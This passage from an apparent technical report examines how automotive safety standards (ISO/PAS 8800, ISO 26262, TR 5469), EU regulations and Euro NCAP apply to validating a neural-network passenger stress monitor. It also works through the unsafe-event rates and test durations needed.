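The ballot on the new edition of ISO 26262 runs into January 2027, so the 2018 edition still applies. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) listed artificial intelligence among the topics for the update and gave 2027 as the earliest likely publication date. In February 2026, 14 months after publishing ISO/PAS 8800, ISO recorded the decision to revise it. The new series begins with ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which defines vocabulary and concepts. A team starting work on a stress monitor now would have to use the 2024 text of ISO/PAS 8800 and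 expect it to change.

ISO/PAS 8800 is the most relevant of these documents because it adapts both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It leaves hazard analysis to those standards and covers the work that follows from it, including the data, the tests, the safety argument and monitoring after release. It does not require a specific accuracy or number of test drivers. According to its introduction, AI in cars is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements, so each project has to build its own argument that the risk is acceptable.

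ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) gives guidance on design, testing and the period after release for the whole automated driving system. One annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. Bacciu and colleagues drew on the work on ISO/TS 5083 for the idea that a passenger's fitness can become relevant to safety. For industry in general, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project for the first part of TS 22440, is intended to set requirements, whereas TR 5469 only provided information. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will add worked examples.

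According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 asks for a two-way link between each safety requirement for the AI and the requirements for its dataset. If a carmaker requires the monitor to recognise stress in people who take beta blockers, for example, the dataset needs recordings of such people. If it has none, the gap can be traced back to the unproven requirement. But if nobody thought to include beta blockers in the requirements, the dataset will look complete without them. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) offers a process for finding such gaps, with camera-like perception of the road as its main example.

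Bacciu and colleagues add the rule that engineers must not use the data for measuring robustness in any step of training, including choosing features and calculating scaling constants. Several of the studies of new drivers described earlier would break this rule because they scaled signals with the test person's own minimum and maximum.

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 surveys ways of assessing a neural network's robustness, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Under the first document, Bacciu and colleagues classify POPQORN as an empirical method because its results depend on the chosen samples. But it computes a proof for each sample, so it could also count as formal.

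### Fault tests on an LSTM

Skoglund and colleagues illustrate an assessment under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 with an LSTM, a recurrent network that estimated the remaining charge in an electric car's battery from 300 time steps of voltage, current and temperature. Underestimating the charge can lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, fire.

The first step was to divide the system between the standards. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained network, and ISO 26262 covers conventional components, including conventional software that prepares the signals. In a stress monitor, a conventional heartbeat detector would fall under ISO 26262 even though its output feeds a neural network.

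They listed the typical sensor failures from ISO 26262: readings out of range, offsets, values stuck within the normal range, and oscillation. They simulated stuck values by fixing one bit of each stored input at 0 or 1. Faults in the voltage signal disturbed the estimate most and faults in temperature least, although fixing a temperature bit at 0 had changed the data the most. The size of an input error therefore did not reliably predict its effect on the estimate.

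Some faults had no effect over part of the input range. The inputs lay between 0 and 1, and for values from 0.5 to 1 the eleventh bit is already 1, so forcing it to 1 changes nothing. For a value of 0.3 the bit is 0, and forcing it to 1 turns the reading into 1.2. The voltage fault therefore did no harm until the battery fell below about 44% charge. A carmaker that tested a similar fault only at high heart rates could miss an error that affects every calm driver.

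The proposed safeguard is a safety cage, a simple non-AI monitor that blocks the network's output when voltage and temperature show that the battery is in danger. The cage can meet the strict safety requirements if it catches every dangerous failure of the network. If it misses some, the network has to meet part of the requirements itself. The experiment did not test the cage.

This pattern is harder to apply to stress. Battery temperature is closely tied to the risk of fire, but no simple reading shows that a person is too stressed to drive. A cage could reject a missing signal or a heart rate of 300 beats a minute. But 72 beats a minute may be high for one passenger and normal for another, which a cage could not detect, so safety would still depend mostly on the network.

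### Networks that change after approval

TR 5469 allows a network to keep learning after release only at level D, and not at levels A to C, because continued learning moves its behaviour away from what engineers tested. Test-time adaptation and fine-tuning in the car would therefore be acceptable for choosing a comfortable driving style but not for deciding whether a passenger can take over driving.

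A personal resting baseline is a borderline case. The network's weights stay fixed, and the baseline is arguably another input, but a wrong baseline can change every later estimate, much as a wrong weight would. A cautious manufacturer would test the network together with the rule that computes the baseline, including cases where the driver was already tired when the car recorded the baseline.

ISO/PAS 8800 has provisions for collecting field data and for re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. These suit a manufacturer that retrains one network centrally and sends it to all its cars, but they are poorly suited to a separate network for each driver, because nobody could test 100,000 drivers' networks individually at length.

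Validation is easier if the car can adjust only the alarm threshold, and only between two fixed values, because engineers can test both. The highest threshold produces the most missed cases and the lowest produces the most false alarms, so the error rates at every setting in between fall within the tested limits. Engineers cannot bound the effects of changes to recurrent weights this way.

### EU rules and Euro NCAP

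The EU has required drowsiness warnings in all new cars since July 2024 (Regulation 2021/1341) and distraction warnings since July 2026 (Regulation 2023/2590). Neither regulation requires heart or skin sensors. The distraction rules concern where the driver is looking, for example a downward glance of more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, so a network that uses only physiological signals could not meet them.

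The drowsiness warning system must switch on above 70 km/h and warn a driver whose sleepiness reaches 8 on the nine-point Karolinska scale. The manufacturer tests the system with at least ten people, on the road or in a simulator, and it must detect about 40% of drowsy cases on average.

Such a test would probably not expose the failures described in this report. If nine drivers got a warning in half of the cases and the tenth never got one, the average would be 45%, enough to pass. A sample of ten people may also include none of the drivers for whom the system fails. Noise could go unnoticed too, since a system that loses its signal for half of the drive could still reach 40% if it worked well during the other half. A pass mark of 40% is understandable for a warning that adds to the driver's own judgement, but it would be far too low for a monitor that decides whether to rely on the driver.

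Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, looks more closely at differences between people. Under the protocol it introduced in 2023, manufacturers had to show that driver monitoring works for ages 16 to 80, small and large drivers, all skin tones and a range of eyelid openings, as well as with glasses and at night. Manufacturers supply much of the evidence, and the test laboratory does spot checks. The list covers conditions that can cause errors in camera-based monitoring. A comparable list for physiological signals would include irregular heartbeats, heart medicines, dry skin, gloves and one-handed driving.

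Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on representative data, robustness and monitoring after sale, do not apply directly to vehicles that already need type approval, but the EU has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act also restricts emotion recognition and, since February 2025, has banned it at work except for medical or safety reasons. It does not count fatigue as an emotion, and gives the detection of tired professional drivers as an example, but it is less clear whether stress counts. If it does, the ban could cover a system that adjusts a company lorry's driving style to the driver's stress, because comfort is not one of the exceptions. Comfort-only use is the easiest to approve under TR 5469, but employers may find it harder to justify legally than safety use.

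### Counting unsafe events

Accuracy is a poor measure of safety because it treats all errors alike. A monitor that makes one estimate a minute and is right 95% of the time produces three errors an hour. If all three are false alarms, the sport mode is off more often than necessary, but if they all classify an unfit passenger as fit, the car relies three times an hour on someone who cannot help.

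In their 2021 paper, Bacciu and colleagues proposed safety performance indicators (SPIs), which measure how often something unsafe happens. For the TEACHING car, one SPI could be the number of times per 1,000 hours that the sport mode is on while the passenger is unfit. Other SPIs would measure failures in individual parts, such as undetected electrode failures. Before testing, engineers set a limit for each SPI and decide how many hours or kilometres to test. The paper defines no specific SPIs or limits for the stress network.

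Experts from China and the United States are jointly leading a new international standard project that may soon set a failure limit for AI in cars, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report on a Chinese government portal. Li Bo of the Chinese automotive standards institute gives a maximum of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, which engineers would then divide among the AI subsystems.

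That division is difficult. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its parts, which is not the case for Level 3 cars. An example shows what the step involves. Suppose the car needs its passenger's help once in 100 hours of sport mode, the passenger is unfit on 5% of those occasions, and the monitor misses a share m of the unfit passengers. The rate of unsafe events per hour is

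0.01 × 0.05 × m = 0.0005 m

For a limit of 1 in 10,000 hours, m may be as high as 20%. If the monitor may account for only a tenth of that limit, m must stay below 2%. Both values of m depend directly on the 5% figure, which nobody can measure without a reliable way of telling who is unfit.

### How long a test has to last

If unsafe events occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a test without any event has to be long enough that this chance is at most 5%:

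e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

A limit of 1 in 10,000 hours requires about 30,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving eight hours a day, would need 38 days. A subsystem limited to a tenth of that rate would need ten times as long.

A system that meets the limit can still fail this test by chance. If its true event rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without an event. Engineers can allow one event instead, but the test must then last about 47,000 hours.

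The calculation also assumes that someone notices every unsafe event. A crash is obvious, but if the monitor classifies a stressed passenger as calm, the error goes unnoticed unless another method measures the stress. If that method detects only half of the unsafe events, the required test time doubles to 60,000 hours.

The constant rate is the weakest assumption. Suppose the monitor is unsafe once every 100 hours for one driver in ten and never for the others. The average is one event per 1,000 hours, ten times the limit. A test with ten drivers at 3,000 hours each has a 35% chance of including only unaffected drivers and finishing without an event. The monitor would almost certainly fail a test with 300 drivers at 100 hours each, although the total hours are the same.

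Engineers need to test a minimum number of people as well as a minimum number of hours. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor fails for fewer than 1% of drivers, they must test it on about 300 randomly chosen drivers without a failure. Volunteers from the manufacturer's staff are not a random sample, however many hours they drive.

Each driving condition also needs enough test hours of its own. If 2% of a 30,000-hour test takes place in snow and no event occurs in those 600 hours, the test shows only that the event rate in snow is below about one per 200 hours. Likewise, if passengers are unfit 1% of the time, only 300 of the 30,000 hours test whether the monitor recognises an unfit passenger.

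Targeted tests can reduce the burden. To show that m is below 2%, engineers need to test about 150 independent cases of unfit passengers without a miss, which is feasible in a simulator or on a closed track. They must then argue that those cases resemble unfit passengers on real roads, which is hard because simulators, stressors and labels differ.

When the network is updated, test hours driven with the old version may no longer count towards validation. Engineers can replay recorded signals through the new version, which is much cheaper than driving again. This works as long as the network's estimates did not influence the drive. In the TEACHING car, the estimates feed back into how the car drives, so recorded signals cannot fully replace new drives.
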